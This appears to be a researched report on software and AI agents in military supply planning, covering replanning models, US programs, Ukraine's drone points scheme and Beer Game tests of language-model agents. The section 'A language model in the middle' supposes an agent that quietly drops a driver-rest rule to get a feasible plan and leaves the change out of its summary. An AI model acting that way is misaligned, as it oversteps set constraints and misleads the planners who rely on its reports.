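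The policies also tended to send no drones to some of the riskiest outposts, which then depended on convoys. Skipping dangerous destinations makes sense in this model because a ton counts the same wherever it is delivered, but a brigade commander might value those deliveries differently. The simulated losses also look high. Three unmanned K-MAX helicopters flew over 1,700 supply missions for the Marines in Afghanistan, and one crashed. At the model's average low-threat loss rate of about 1% per round trip, about 17 aircraft would have been lost over that many missions. The Marines may have avoided the worst days, but if the real risk is lower than the model assumes, there is less to gain from holding drones back.

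*Approximate dynamic programming for the dispatch of military medical evacuation assets* (Rettke, Robbins and Lunday, 2016) applies the same approach to medical evacuation helicopters, where sending the nearest helicopter now may leave none close by for a more urgent casualty later. According to *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (2025), researchers have tested such methods on simulated high-intensity conflicts in Azerbaijan and Korea.

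### Three days to one

DART, the first replanning software that mattered in a war, left the changes to human planners. Before 1990, US planners kept a deployment plan as a huge database of what had to move, when and by which route. Changing the plan often took longer than the crisis it was for, according to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992). DART put the database on desktop workstations with a fast simulation of the ships and aircraft. A planner could change a port or a date, run the simulation to see whether the ships and aircraft could carry out the new plan, and try again.

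DART was a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its developers installed it at US Transportation Command in August 1990 and soon redirected it to the build-up for the Gulf War. Berliner and colleagues report that the time between running a simulation and being able to act on it fell from days to minutes. BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a final report by the main contractor, credits DART with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one. Both figures come from the developers. The computing became hundreds of times faster, but planners still had to find the errors, decide what to change and agree on it, which is probably why the whole job became only three times faster.

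In the same war, the US Air Force was flying more than 100 missions a day to the Gulf, and a typical mission took three days and visited at least seven airfields. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes ADANS, a set of decision aids that helped schedule the airlift. A national laboratory developed ADANS with the airlift command.

The next step was to automate the drafting of options. In a demonstration at US Central Command in early 1992, a program called SOCAP produced several outline plans with guidance from planners. A second program expanded an outline into a list of units and supplies, and DART tested whether transport could move them all in time.

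In 1996 DARPA began the Advanced Logistics Project, an $80 million effort to build software that could track supplies, plan and replan, according to *The DARPA advanced logistics project* (2003). Its many small programs, called agents, could each represent an organization such as a depot or a transport unit. These agents followed rules written by programmers and were not AI agents in today's sense. A successor, UltraLog, was supposed to keep working during an attack. Its solicitation, published in SAM Daily in July 2000, called for over 1,000 agents that could support 180 days of operations after losing up to 45% of their computing infrastructure. Capability could fall by no more than 20% and performance by no more than 30%.

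*A Framework to Control Emergent Survivability* (2004) describes a prototype with more than 1,092 agents on over 85 machines, so the developers at least reached their target size. But after Hurricane Katrina, *Darpa's Crisis Code* (2005) lamented that the software, which seemed well suited to such a disaster, was not in wider use.

Some recent tools are closer to DART than to UltraLog. Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* describes ARTIV, which the command received in 2024. ARTIV uses conventional optimization to choose aircraft, crews and routes. It can then simulate an enemy's attempts to disrupt the plan and recommend backups. A planner moves a slider to favour efficiency, speed or resilience. Retired Gen. Paul Selva, who co-founded the company that sells ARTIV, says a run takes five to ten minutes. At the time, ARTIV could not send its results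 to the tools that give aircraft their orders, so people had to put its plans into effect.

### Counting shells from the gun

In 2025, logistics planners in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tried to automate the beginning of the cycle for artillery ammunition. Payne and Tan (2026), who work on the corps's logistics staff, explain in *From Reactive to Proactive* that planners had to contact units constantly and add up their ammunition by hand before each targeting meeting. The Army's artillery control system, AFATDS, already logged the rounds fired in each mission, so the planners wanted to send that log straight to a logistics display.

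They first tried this from May 5 to 9, during an exercise called Scarlet Dragon 25-2. Working with engineers from the software company Palantir, they connected AFATDS to a display they had built themselves. The connection worked only briefly, because the AFATDS terminal's network address kept changing and the engineers had to keep reconfiguring the link. When such a link drops, the display can keep showing the last count it received, which is out of date if the guns have kept firing.

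In the next exercise, from August 11 to 15, the connection held throughout, and three companies' systems received the data. One of them, Rune Technologies' TyrOS, used the firing data to generate complete resupply options, called courses of action, for a commander to consider. This is the clearest public example of a military exercise in which software turned live consumption data into resupply options. Payne and Tan call it a major success, but they don't report how good the options were, how much time they saved or whether anyone carried one out.

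A soldier enters the type and number of rounds at the gun by hand, so the corps still needs traditional reports to verify its stocks. The forecast in the planners' display assumes that every unit fires its full daily ration. If a battery has 600 rounds and a daily ration of 200 but fires only 50 a day, the forecast shows it running out in three days, when it has enough for 12. The forecast also assumes that every planned resupply mission succeeds. A replanning program needs both current data and forecasts, but the exercises improved the data much more than the forecasts.

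Payne and Tan hope that a battery's firing could one day automatically trigger a production requirement at a factory. With a forecast like this one, the factory would receive an order based on the ration, for shells that nobody had fired.

### A language model in the middle

Planners can also use such tools through an AI agent, which runs on a language model. A planner might type that the main bridge is closed until tomorrow and ask whether Bravo can still get its fuel. The agent turns the question into a series of requests to other programs. It marks the bridge as closed in a routing tool, gets Bravo's expected consumption from a forecasting tool and passes both results to an optimizer. Then it describes the optimizer's plan in ordinary English. If it has permission, it can also send the orders.

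The optimizer's arithmetic is usually the most dependable part of this chain, and many errors occur when information passes from one step to the next. The agent could mark the wrong bridge as closed, use a forecast from before the attack order, or enter litres where a tool expects gallons. If Bravo has 3,600 litres above its reserve, that is about 950 gallons, which lasts less than five hours at 200 gallons an hour. A tool that treats the figure as gallons would calculate 18 hours, and the tanker would arrive too late even if every later calculation were correct.

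A subtler error can occur when the optimizer finds no plan that satisfies every rule. The agent may drop a rule, such as the minimum rest for drivers, and try again. If its summary leaves this out, the planner sees a workable plan and doesn't know that it breaks a rule. A log of every tool request would show the change, but only if someone reads it. It is safer to keep the rest rule inside the optimizer, where the agent can't remove it.

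Olsen considers supply work well suited to AI agents because it generates so much measurable data. He expects future Army exercises to include software that coordinates resupply autonomously, as well as analysis tools that work without a network connection. Both were still plans when he wrote in January 2026.

### Sixty pallets and a false report

Software that replans quickly can also replan too often. In a version of the two-island example with no enemy, the stock is split 80/20 in favour of A. Moving a pallet once the need is known still costs 3, but moving it now costs only 1.

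A report then lowers the probability of the first scenario from 0.6 to 0.3. If the stock stays where it is, the expected cost of later transfers is 0.7 × 3 × 60 = 126. If 60 pallets move to B now, the move costs 60 and later transfers have an expected cost of 0.3 × 3 × 60 = 54, for a total of 114. Moving the pallets now lowers the expected cost by 12, so the program orders the move.

The next day the report turns out to be false, and the probability is still 0.6. The force has spent 60 on the move, and its expected cost for later transfers has risen from 72 to 108, so it is 96 worse off. Moving the pallets back would cost another 60 and save only 36, so the program leaves them where they are.

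The move gains 12 if the report is true and loses 96 if it is false, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the report is true exceeds 96 ÷ 108, or about 89%. The program went wrong by treating the report as certain.

The cost of moving already prevents some needless changes. With a cost of 1 per pallet, the program moves stock to B only if the probability falls below one third, and moves it back only if the probability rises above two thirds. If the program ignored that cost, it would switch at one half, and an estimate that wavered between 0.49 and 0.51 could keep sending 60 pallets back and forth. An AI agent that gives different answers to the same question could also cause repeated moves.

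Designers can add damping rules, which make a plan slower to change. The table shows how three of them would handle the report.

| Rule | If the report is false | If the report is true |
|---|---|---|
| No damping rule | Loses 96 | Gains 12 |
| Ignore any saving below 20 | Loses nothing | Misses the gain of 12 |
| Move only 20 pallets at first | Loses 32 | Gains 4 at first |
| Average each new estimate with the old one | Loses nothing unless the false report recurs | Moves the stock after the fourth matching report |

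Another common rule is that the software cannot change orders scheduled for the next day or two. Crews then know what they will be doing, and someone has time to correct a false report.

Damping also delays the response to real changes, which can be dangerous. Bravo's fuel consumption really did jump from 200 to 300 gallons an hour, but a program that averages the two figures gets 250 and calculates that Bravo will reach its reserve in 14.4 hours. The tanker is due in 14, so the plan passes the check, and Bravo starts using its reserve two hours before the fuel arrives. One damping rule for every item would be a poor choice, because false alarms are the worse mistake for pallets that are expensive to move and not yet needed, while missed alarms are usually worse for a company in combat.

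### One tanker, two plans

If Bravo and Charlie each have their own copy of the software and jamming cuts them off from headquarters and each other, both copies can keep replanning from the last data they shared. Suppose there is one spare tanker nearby and each copy assigns it to its own unit. Each plan is sensible given the data its copy has, but nobody discovers the conflict until the tanker crew receives two orders or the network returns.

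Some records are easy to combine after an outage. If one unit burned 2,000 gallons of fuel and another burned 1,500, headquarters subtracts 3,500 from the total, whichever report arrives first. Each report needs a unique number so that the software doesn't count it twice. A report of a fuel level also needs the time of the reading, or a six-hour-old level that has just arrived could overwrite a newer one.

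Conflicting orders are harder to reconcile because a tanker can't be split between them. The software can follow the latest order, favor the unit with the higher priority, or ask a person. But if the tanker has already emptied its load at Bravo, it has no fuel to deliver to Charlie, whichever order takes precedence. The new plan has to start from where the vehicles and supplies actually are, even if headquarters would have chosen differently.

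Planners can prevent this kind of conflict by dividing shared stocks in advance. If two units share a reserve of 50 pallets, each might be allowed to take 25 without contacting anyone, so together they cannot take more than it holds. But if one unit needs 40 pallets and the other needs five, the first is 15 short while 20 sit unused.

The software can also reorder supplies that are already on the road. If a depot sends 30 pallets just before the network fails, and the unit's copy of the software has no record of them, that copy calculates a shortage and orders 30 more. The second order goes out as soon as the connection returns. To avoid this, the software could hold new orders until it has combined the records and settled the conflicts, and then replan once. Units would have to wait a little longer for supplies, just after an outage in which some may have run short.

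## Which armed forces use such software, and what does it decide alone?

As of late 2026, the US military lets software buy routine parts and handle routine paperwork without a person approving each order. Published accounts of software used closer to the fighting describe it forecasting, summarizing or recommending, while people make the decisions. The evidence is all American except for one Ukrainian scheme, so it can't show whether China, Britain or other NATO countries have gone further.

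In the last column of the table, "user" means someone who works with the software, "official" means someone who speaks for the organization that owns it, and "seller" means its maker. Sellers know their products best, but they have the most reason to exaggerate.

| System | What it does, and for whom | Who approves | Arrangement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated buying | Requests quotes and awards small contracts for the US Defense Logistics Agency | Nobody approves each order; staff fix exceptions | Acts and reports | Official |
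| Software bots | Move records and send notices at the same agency | Nobody, where bots run unattended | Acts and reports | Official |
| Joint Sustainment Decision Tool | Flags shortages and suggests remedies; prototypes for several US commands | Planners and senior leaders | Recommends | User |
| Unnamed AI tools | Help an Army command choose what to store in the Pacific | The command's staff | Recommends | User |
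| Manifest (Tagup) | Compares courses of action for Marines in the Pacific | Marine planners | Recommends | User and seller |
| Navigator (Gallatin) | Forecasts needs and tests plans for an Army corps | Corps and sustainment staffs | Recommends | Seller |
| C3 AI's application | Forecasts parts, fuel and munitions for the Army | Not stated | Apparently recommends | Seller |
| TyrOS and Saga (Rune) | Draft supply plans for Army and Marine units; can pass tasks to driverless vehicles | Commanders, for plans; not stated for vehicles | Recommends; unclear for vehicles | Seller |
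| DEFCON AI's Marine project | Tests and installs logistics software | No supply decision described | None | Seller |
| Palantir's ammunition system | Will track the Army's ammunition | No supply decision described | None | Official |
| Wartime apps | Summarize cables and cargo movements for US Transportation Command | Commander and staff | Informs only | Official |
| Agent Network | Presents targeting options to US commanders | Commanders | Recommends | Official |
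| Ukraine's points system | Credits drone units for confirmed strikes | Staff check the videos; units choose what to buy | Acts after approval | Officials and soldiers |

### Ten thousand orders a day

The Defense Logistics Agency manages the supply chains that all the US services share. Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said the agency handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). This is by far the largest published figure for military supply software acting without approval, but readers can easily infer too much from it.

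Some of these orders come from a program for one-off purchases that requests quotes from suppliers, evaluates them and awards the contract. *DLA's Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades* (Perry, 2025) reports that in the year to May 2024 the program issued over 400,000 requests for quotes and made 151,311 awards worth $1.086 billion, or about $7,200 each. A team of 30 people ran it. The agency estimates that doing the same work by hand would have taken more than 400 additional contracting specialists, so the team can't have examined each award the way a specialist would.

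But 151,311 awards a year is only about 600 per working day, and a related program for small long-term contracts adds only about 12,000 delivery orders a year. Most of the 10,000 are probably orders under larger contracts that people had already negotiated. If so, the supplier and price are settled before the software acts, and it has much less to decide than a reader might assume from the 10,000 figure.

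Automation is the default under the agency's purchasing rules, and the software needs no permission to make an ordinary purchase. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *13.003 Policy*, every item is a candidate for an automated request for quotes, except services, items without a national stock number and orders under a certain type of existing contract. To exclude any other item or purchase, staff must record a reason and get approval from the head of contracting for that supply chain. Each buying organization reports its exclusions every month, and a separate official approves changes to the system's exclusion settings.

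People also step in when the software can't finish an order. Roberts said the next step was to stop the system from having to "kick out" orders for a human to fix. These rejected orders don't necessarily contain the worst mistakes. The system could process an order for 500 pumps instead of 50 if every field on the form is valid, but reject an otherwise correct order because the supplier code is missing.

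The one-off program chooses a supplier for something the agency has already decided to buy. It doesn't decide which brigade should receive the part or whether to empty a depot in one region to fill another. Most errors should therefore be small and recoverable, though a mistake over even a cheap seal can keep an aircraft on the ground.

### What the bots do

The agency's own descriptions of its bots are much more modest than Konkel's report that nearly 200 AI bots are already running autonomously there. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes a team at the agency's Weapons Support branch whose members learned to build bots for their own offices. The bots route referrals, generate reports, notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery and tidy up records after a contract award. Skelton calls this work repetitive and rule-based. Across 20 uses, the bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved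 about 18,000 hours, or roughly 14 minutes a record, which is about how long it takes to copy data from one system to another and check it.

The Defense Logistics Agency says that it began using unattended bots, which run without people, in 2018, and that it was the first federal organization to develop them. By February 2021 it had put bots into 109 processes, 86 of which needed no human interaction, according to *Pentagon’s logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency* (Molinaro, 2021). The growth from 86 unattended processes to nearly 200 bots in five years could have happened without any change in the kind of work the bots do.

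The phrase "agentic-AI bots" in Konkel implies that some of the newer bots may be AI agents. An agent would be harder to predict than a script that always fetches the same receipt from the same folder. It would be worth knowing how many of the 200 bots are agents, and which of the 200 can place an order or move stock.

The agency's leaders describe a limited role for AI. In February 2026 Roberts said that the goal was for AI to enable decisions, not make them, and that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), he described the coming "digital employee" as an assistant to the workforce.

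In July the agency opened a center to speed up its use of AI. Its deputy director, Sean De Lorenzo, gave the example of a wildfire approaching a warehouse. A map would show the fire line and the buildings at risk, and staff would ask whether to move the inventory (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). The center's director, Maj. Gen. Stephanie Howard, imagined agents running in the background to flag things that need attention. The wildfire example is the closest the agency's accounts come to describing a decision about where to put stock, and a person still makes that decision.

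The agency is cautious about AI, but it lets software place thousands of orders a day. Roberts separates automation from AI, and he told Nextgov that the agency was focusing its AI investment on deterministic models, which give the same output whenever they get the same input. Staff can test such a program thoroughly before they trust it. They can also find a bad rule and fix it with one correction, but until they do, the program will repeat the same mistake on every order the rule covers.

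### Options for planners

Maj. Gen. Gavin Gardner commands the 8th Theater Sustainment Command, which supplies the US Army in the Pacific. In Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026), he says that the Army can't store everything near the front, and that his command is using AI to help identify which items to store there. This is the clearest statement by a user that AI already informs prepositioning in peacetime. He names no product and gives no results, and as he describes it, his staff still choose what to store.

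The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is meant to serve several US military commands at once. It combines data from many systems and looks for places where one disruption would affect several kinds of supply, such as a port that handles both fuel and food. It then warns planners or senior leaders and suggests responses. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded two prototype contracts in January 2026. Logisticians at Pacific Command, Northern Command, US Army Europe and Africa, and the Defense Logistics Agency are testing the tool or commenting on it, and the work runs until at least March 2027, according to Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain*.

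Lt. Col. James Toomey, who plans future operations in Northern Command's logistics staff, says the tool can assess the loss of a road network or a port in seconds, while a group working from a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. He also thinks it will reduce bias, because officers who have worked hard on a course of action want it to win. That bias is a real problem in staff work, but an officer could still favor her own plan by setting the software's weights to suit it. Toomey helps to shape the prototype almost daily, so he is well informed about it but not neutral.

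Tagup's Manifest software compares courses of action by their effects on readiness, cost and risk. Tagup says that Manifest cut purchasing costs by 25% and the amount of materiel handled by 30% in Marine medical logistics, with no loss of readiness. In Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*, a spokesperson for Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, says only that the command is testing whether such a tool can combine its data and produce comparisons within hours, a job that can now take days.

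The 25% saving is hard to interpret without knowing what the Marines stopped buying. If they had been throwing away expired drugs and now buy fewer of them, they lost nothing useful. But a unit that buys 75 trauma kits instead of 100 also saves 25%, and its shortage wouldn't show until it had, say, 80 casualties. Peacetime records can't distinguish these cases very well, because so few of the kits get used.

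Gallatin, founded in 2024, announced in June 2026 that III Armored Corps at Fort Hood, Texas, would use its Navigator software in exercises and planning for 18 months. Navigator forecasts consumption of every class of supply and helps staffs develop and stress-test courses of action. Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* (2026) quotes the company's chief product officer, Brian Ballard, as saying that the corps validates these courses of action with its sustainment command "before anyone commits resources". That is an unusually clear description of the approval step, especially from a seller. The step also suits a corps, which plans over months and loses little by spending a day on approval.

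In December 2025, C3 AI announced that an Army office had chosen it to forecast repair-part shortages, fuel consumption and munitions needs for units under attack. C3 AI's *US Army* (2025) advertises "agentic and generative AI" but lists only forecasting tasks. The company says the Defense Logistics Agency and the Air Force already use parts of the product. It doesn't say what happens after a forecast, so classing the software as a system that recommends is an inference.

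### Moving the data first

Two of the larger contracts are mostly for work that has to come before software can make supply decisions alone. One is DEFCON AI's prototype agreement to modernize the Marine Corps' logistics command and control, worth $20 million in the first year and $115 million if it runs for all five years. In the first year, the company will build the system through which the Marines receive, authorize and install logistics software from several vendors, and will test the software in exercises. None of this work allows software to decide anything about supplies, but the Marines would need most of it before they could safely allow that.

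Under a $48.1 million Army contract, Palantir will supply software that replaces nine older systems and tracks ammunition from planning and production until soldiers fire or dispose of it, according to *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026). Better tracking alone won't correct how units forecast their ammunition needs. Terrill cites an Army journal article which found that lower-level units often base these forecasts on assumptions and past trends instead of the training they have scheduled.

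A 2026 case study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that AI could make ammunition resupply for Army artillery and missile units faster with fewer people. The main obstacle was getting the data, much of which exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. A planner who sees an odd number on a slide can phone the battery to ask about it, while software acting alone would have to either use the number or ignore it. Poor data is therefore a better reason to keep a person involved than any weakness in the optimization.

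### The product closest to acting alone

TyrOS, made by Rune Technologies, turned live firing data into resupply options during the XVIII Airborne Corps exercise in August 2025. In 2026 the Army gave Rune a five-year contract worth up to $99 million. The Army will set the funding with each order, and the contract runs to June 2031, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards $99 million contract for AI-enabled TyrOS logistics platform*. Rune says it has deployed the software with the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions, the XVIII Airborne Corps and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, and that the software can recommend courses of action even when communications fail.

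Rune has added two products that are more relevant to the question of human approval. Saga is an AI agent that the company says condenses days of logistics planning into seconds. The Autonomy Development Kit lets makers of driverless vehicles connect them to TyrOS. A connected vehicle reports its position, fuel, battery, faults and cargo capacity, and can receive tasks through the same system.

Together, these products could in principle cover all five steps of Bravo Company's fuel delivery. TyrOS would forecast the shortage, Saga would draft the plan, and a driverless truck would receive the task. Rune's announcement describes the software as recommending plans to commanders, but doesn't say whether a soldier must confirm each task before a vehicle gets it. If the connection works as advertised, an Army unit could let the software decide rather than recommend by changing a permission, with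 no new contract and perhaps no public announcement.

### Supplies in the war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its war with Iran. US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves American troops and cargo worldwide and uses AI, had to work around attacks on bases and disruption near the Strait of Hormuz. It rerouted aircraft through other airfields and prepositioned fuel at a wider range of sites, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026).

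Gen. Randall Reed, the commander, said that "smart" systems helped his staff keep track of events and develop options and decisions faster. He didn't credit software with choosing a route or a fuel site. In describing how the command works, he stressed cooperation with other commands and many small decisions along the way.

During the war, Transcom put data scientists and engineers on the floor of its operations center for the first time, next to the people running the airlift and sealift. They built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, aiming for a basic working version of each within 24 hours, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. One app scanned incoming State Department cables and summarized those that might affect Transcom, for example because a country was restricting flights over its territory. Another reviewed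 a day's aircraft and cargo movements. Each morning Reed could ask it what had happened, and in about 15 seconds it would list the movements and how many were late, a summary that used to take four or five people hours.

A summary affects supplies only by influencing the people who move them. If the program missed a cable about closed airspace, planners might keep sending aircraft that way until a pilot or an embassy corrected them. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, gave the time savings in his interview with Vincent but no error rate. According to Skelton, the Defense Logistics Agency tests its bots against written plans, under both good and bad conditions, before it lets them retrieve a delivery receipt. Transcom, by contrast, was improving its apps from users' comments during the war. It may have had no choice, but hurried testing is a good reason to limit such apps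 to summaries.

The US military had already used AI to help distribute emergency supplies after Hurricane Helene in 2024. An Army system helped responders decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed, according to *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (Wentling, 2024). The responders made the decisions in that case too.

Accounts of AI in the war with Iran concentrate on airstrikes. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports heavy use of Maven, the Palantir platform on which Transcom also built its apps, to plan and coordinate 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Supply seems to have been less well organized. In a paper summarized in Air University's *Epic Fury*, one officer describes supply chain bottlenecks and warns that improvised logistics coordination could cause missions to fail. The officer wants the Air Force to build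 a formal logistics system into its air operations centers, which suggests that software was not already running the supply plan.

### Two or three seconds

The clearest published case of the US military removing a person from a wartime process concerns intelligence, not supplies. From the first day of the war with Iran, Air Force Special Operations Command used AI bots to convert top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and send it to aircrews. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Michael Conley told senators his team had put humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". The bots did in two or three seconds a job that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes.

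"On the loop" usually means a person supervises and can intervene. Nobody can read and veto an intelligence report in three seconds, so in practice this arrangement was probably closer to acting and then reporting. Conley said the command had data showing that the tool had saved many aircraft, but he didn't present it.

Conley's team removed the person to avoid delay. A missile warning that arrives 20 minutes late is useless to a pilot, and the command evidently considered a wrongly released secret the smaller danger. Few supply decisions are that urgent. Waiting an hour for approval does little harm if a ship takes three weeks to cross the Pacific. The argument for removing the person is much stronger for blood or ammunition that a unit will need within hours, and a command could come under pressure to do so for those deliveries in the next war.

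Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, leaves every decision to commanders, at least on paper. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present targeting options within seconds. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reported by Defense One (2026), it doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the department's chief AI office as the leader and Pacific Command and Southern Command among its partners. The project is for battle management and targeting, so it is relevant here mainly because its methods could spread to logistics. Software that scans hundreds of data feeds for targets could monitor fuel levels in much the same way.

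### Drones for points

Ukraine allocates some of its drones by a formula. Under a scheme that began in 2024, drone units upload videos of their strikes, and staff check the footage and award points according to the target, with more for a tank than for a soldier. Units spend their points on drones and other equipment in a state-run online market called Brave1. The government sets the points for each kind of target and changes them as priorities change.

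This is pull supply, in which each unit orders from a budget it earns by fighting, without any forecast of what it will need. A person approves the points, but checks whether the strike in the video really happened, not whether the unit needs drones more than its neighbor.

When drones are scarce, the scheme has the advantage of sending more of them to crews who have shown they can use them. But a unit's success depends partly on where it is. Suppose two equally skilled units start with 100 drones each. One faces a major attack and makes 40 confirmed strikes, while the other holds a quiet sector and makes 10. The first can now buy four times as much. If the enemy then shifts its attack to the quiet sector, the formula will have sent most of the extra drones to the wrong place. Units also get drones through other channels, which reduces this risk.

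Rewards also encourage people to game the system. In July 2025, a soldier complained to the BBC that units were wasting time claiming each other's hits and were attacking already disabled vehicles to earn points. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but it does reveal a weakness in the check, since a genuine video can show a drone hitting a tank that was already a wreck. An American planning tool that gave priority to units reporting the highest consumption would have the same problem, because units would soon learn to report more.

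### Has software moved reserves by itself?

None of these sources shows software moving critical reserves in a military operation without a person's approval. The Defense Logistics Agency's programs buy parts and process records on their own. The wartime apps at Transcom summarized information. The products closest to field units recommend plans, and most are still prototypes or in trials that run into 2027.

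This probably reflects what the US military actually does, not just secrecy. Users, officials and sellers all describe people making the decisions, and sellers would have good reason to advertise it if an army had trusted their software to act alone. The data problems that CSET found would also make full automation difficult.

Still, the evidence could be out of date. Details of Transcom's wartime apps came out about eight months after its engineers began building them, and a change in one unit's software permissions might never be reported. There is less evidence about other countries. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir the same year, and China's military has been buying AI for logistics and maintenance since at least 2020. These deals show what the buyers want the software to do, but not whether an officer must approve its plans before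 supplies move.

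## How reliable have automated supply decisions been?

There is no known case of software moving critical reserves on its own, so the evidence about its reliability comes from simulations and older military software. In simulations, AI agents have run small supply chains much more cheaply than teams of students, but the same agents sometimes do very badly in an identical game. US auditors have repeatedly found errors in the older military software's forecasts and parts records, although people usually made the final decision on what to do about them.

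### Four agents and a lot of beer

The best controlled test uses the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three players order beer from the next one up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Storing beer costs money, and so does every order a player can't fill yet. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments usually take two weeks.

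In the standard version of the beer game, a supply chain simulation, customers buy four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Nothing else changes, but the retailer runs short, orders extra, and then orders extra again because the first delivery hasn't arrived. The wholesaler sees orders rise by more than customer demand did, and raises its own orders by even more. This tendency for swings in orders to grow as they move up a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect. Military supply has a similar structure, with units ordering from depots and depots from factories, often with longer delays.

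Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put an AI agent in each of the four positions. They compared the agents with more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech who had played under the same conditions. Earlier studies of the game found that experienced managers do about as well as students. With no special help, agents running on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, had costs 77% lower. With a spending cap, better instructions and selected data about demand, the Qwen agents' costs were 80% lower.

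The choice of model mattered most. Earlier models, used without help, ran up roughly twice the costs that the students did, and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

More data didn't always help. Telling the agents what customers were buying that week lowered costs for every model. When Long and colleagues added five weeks of history and an analysis of it, the older GPT-4o mini improved a lot, but the more advanced models did worse than when they had only the current figure. Information about stocks and goods in transit, which usually helps human players, often made the bullwhip effect worse. A logistics staff that connects an agent to every available data feed could therefore get worse supply orders and not notice without a controlled comparison.

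### Thirty runs of the same game

These savings are averages. Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times, and the results varied widely even though the customers, instructions and rules stayed the same. The table shows the spread as the standard deviation divided by the average cost. The figures for the spending cap are calculated from the percentage changes that Long and colleagues report.

| Agents | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Spread |
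|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average game and more than the average student team's game. (The savings of 33% and 77% imply student averages of about 5,900 and 6,900, so the published figures probably come from more than one batch of games.) Qwen's worst game cost less than the average game of either of the other two models. Because reliability at this job depends so much on the model, it makes little sense to ask whether AI agents in general are reliable.

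Long and colleagues call the instability they found "agent bullwhip". To measure it, take one week of the game and look at what each agent ordered in that week across all the runs. Then calculate

agent bullwhip ratio = Var(orders of one agent) ÷ Var(orders of the next agent towards the customer)

where Var is the variance across runs. A ratio above 1 means that orders become less predictable as they move up the chain. As an invented example, if the variance in week 15 is 2 for the retailer, 10 for the wholesaler, 40 for the distributor and 120 for the factory, the ratios are 5, 4 and 3. The variance of the factory's order is then 60 times that of the retailer's. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings from week to week within one game, so orders could look fairly smooth in any single game and still come out differently each time.

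The variance in orders also grew over time, because a slightly unusual order in week 3 changes the stock in week 5, which changes the next order. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so changes in customer demand can't have been the cause. In a military supply chain with the same problem, the depots furthest from the fighting, which handle the largest quantities, would get the least predictable orders.

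### Voting, caps and training

Asking the model several times and using its most common answer did not reduce the spread between runs when Long and colleagues tried it with 10 answers for each decision and then with 100. They explain that the model has no stable ordering policy. It overreacts to unfilled orders and overlooks goods already on the way, so asking again mostly repeats the bad reasoning. That explains the high costs but not the spread, because repeating the same mistake every time would make all the runs identical. The most common answer must still have changed between runs, perhaps because the model was almost evenly split between, say, ordering 8 and ordering 20.

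Capping each agent's spending at twice the total customer demand worked better. The cap stopped panic buying after a shortage and cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen, Long and colleagues report a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another, so even averages over 30 games may be less precise than they look.

The researchers had to know the total demand to set this cap. Customers in the standard game buy 184 units over 25 weeks, so the cap would allow each agent roughly 368. If an emergency tripled demand to 552, the same cap would cause a shortage. Long and colleagues acknowledge that limits are hard to choose when demand is uncertain, as it always is in war.

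Training gave the best results. The model played many simulated games, and the researchers reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than its other attempts. Demand was random in the training games but followed the standard jump from four to eight in the test, so the model hadn't simply memorized the test. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly further.

When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that training needs information about costs across the whole system, but each agent's reward in their successful version also came from its own later costs. The more important difference is probably that the successful version used a single model that learned from all four positions. If so, the Army, Navy and Air Force could each train supply software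 on their own records and end up with programs that work badly together.

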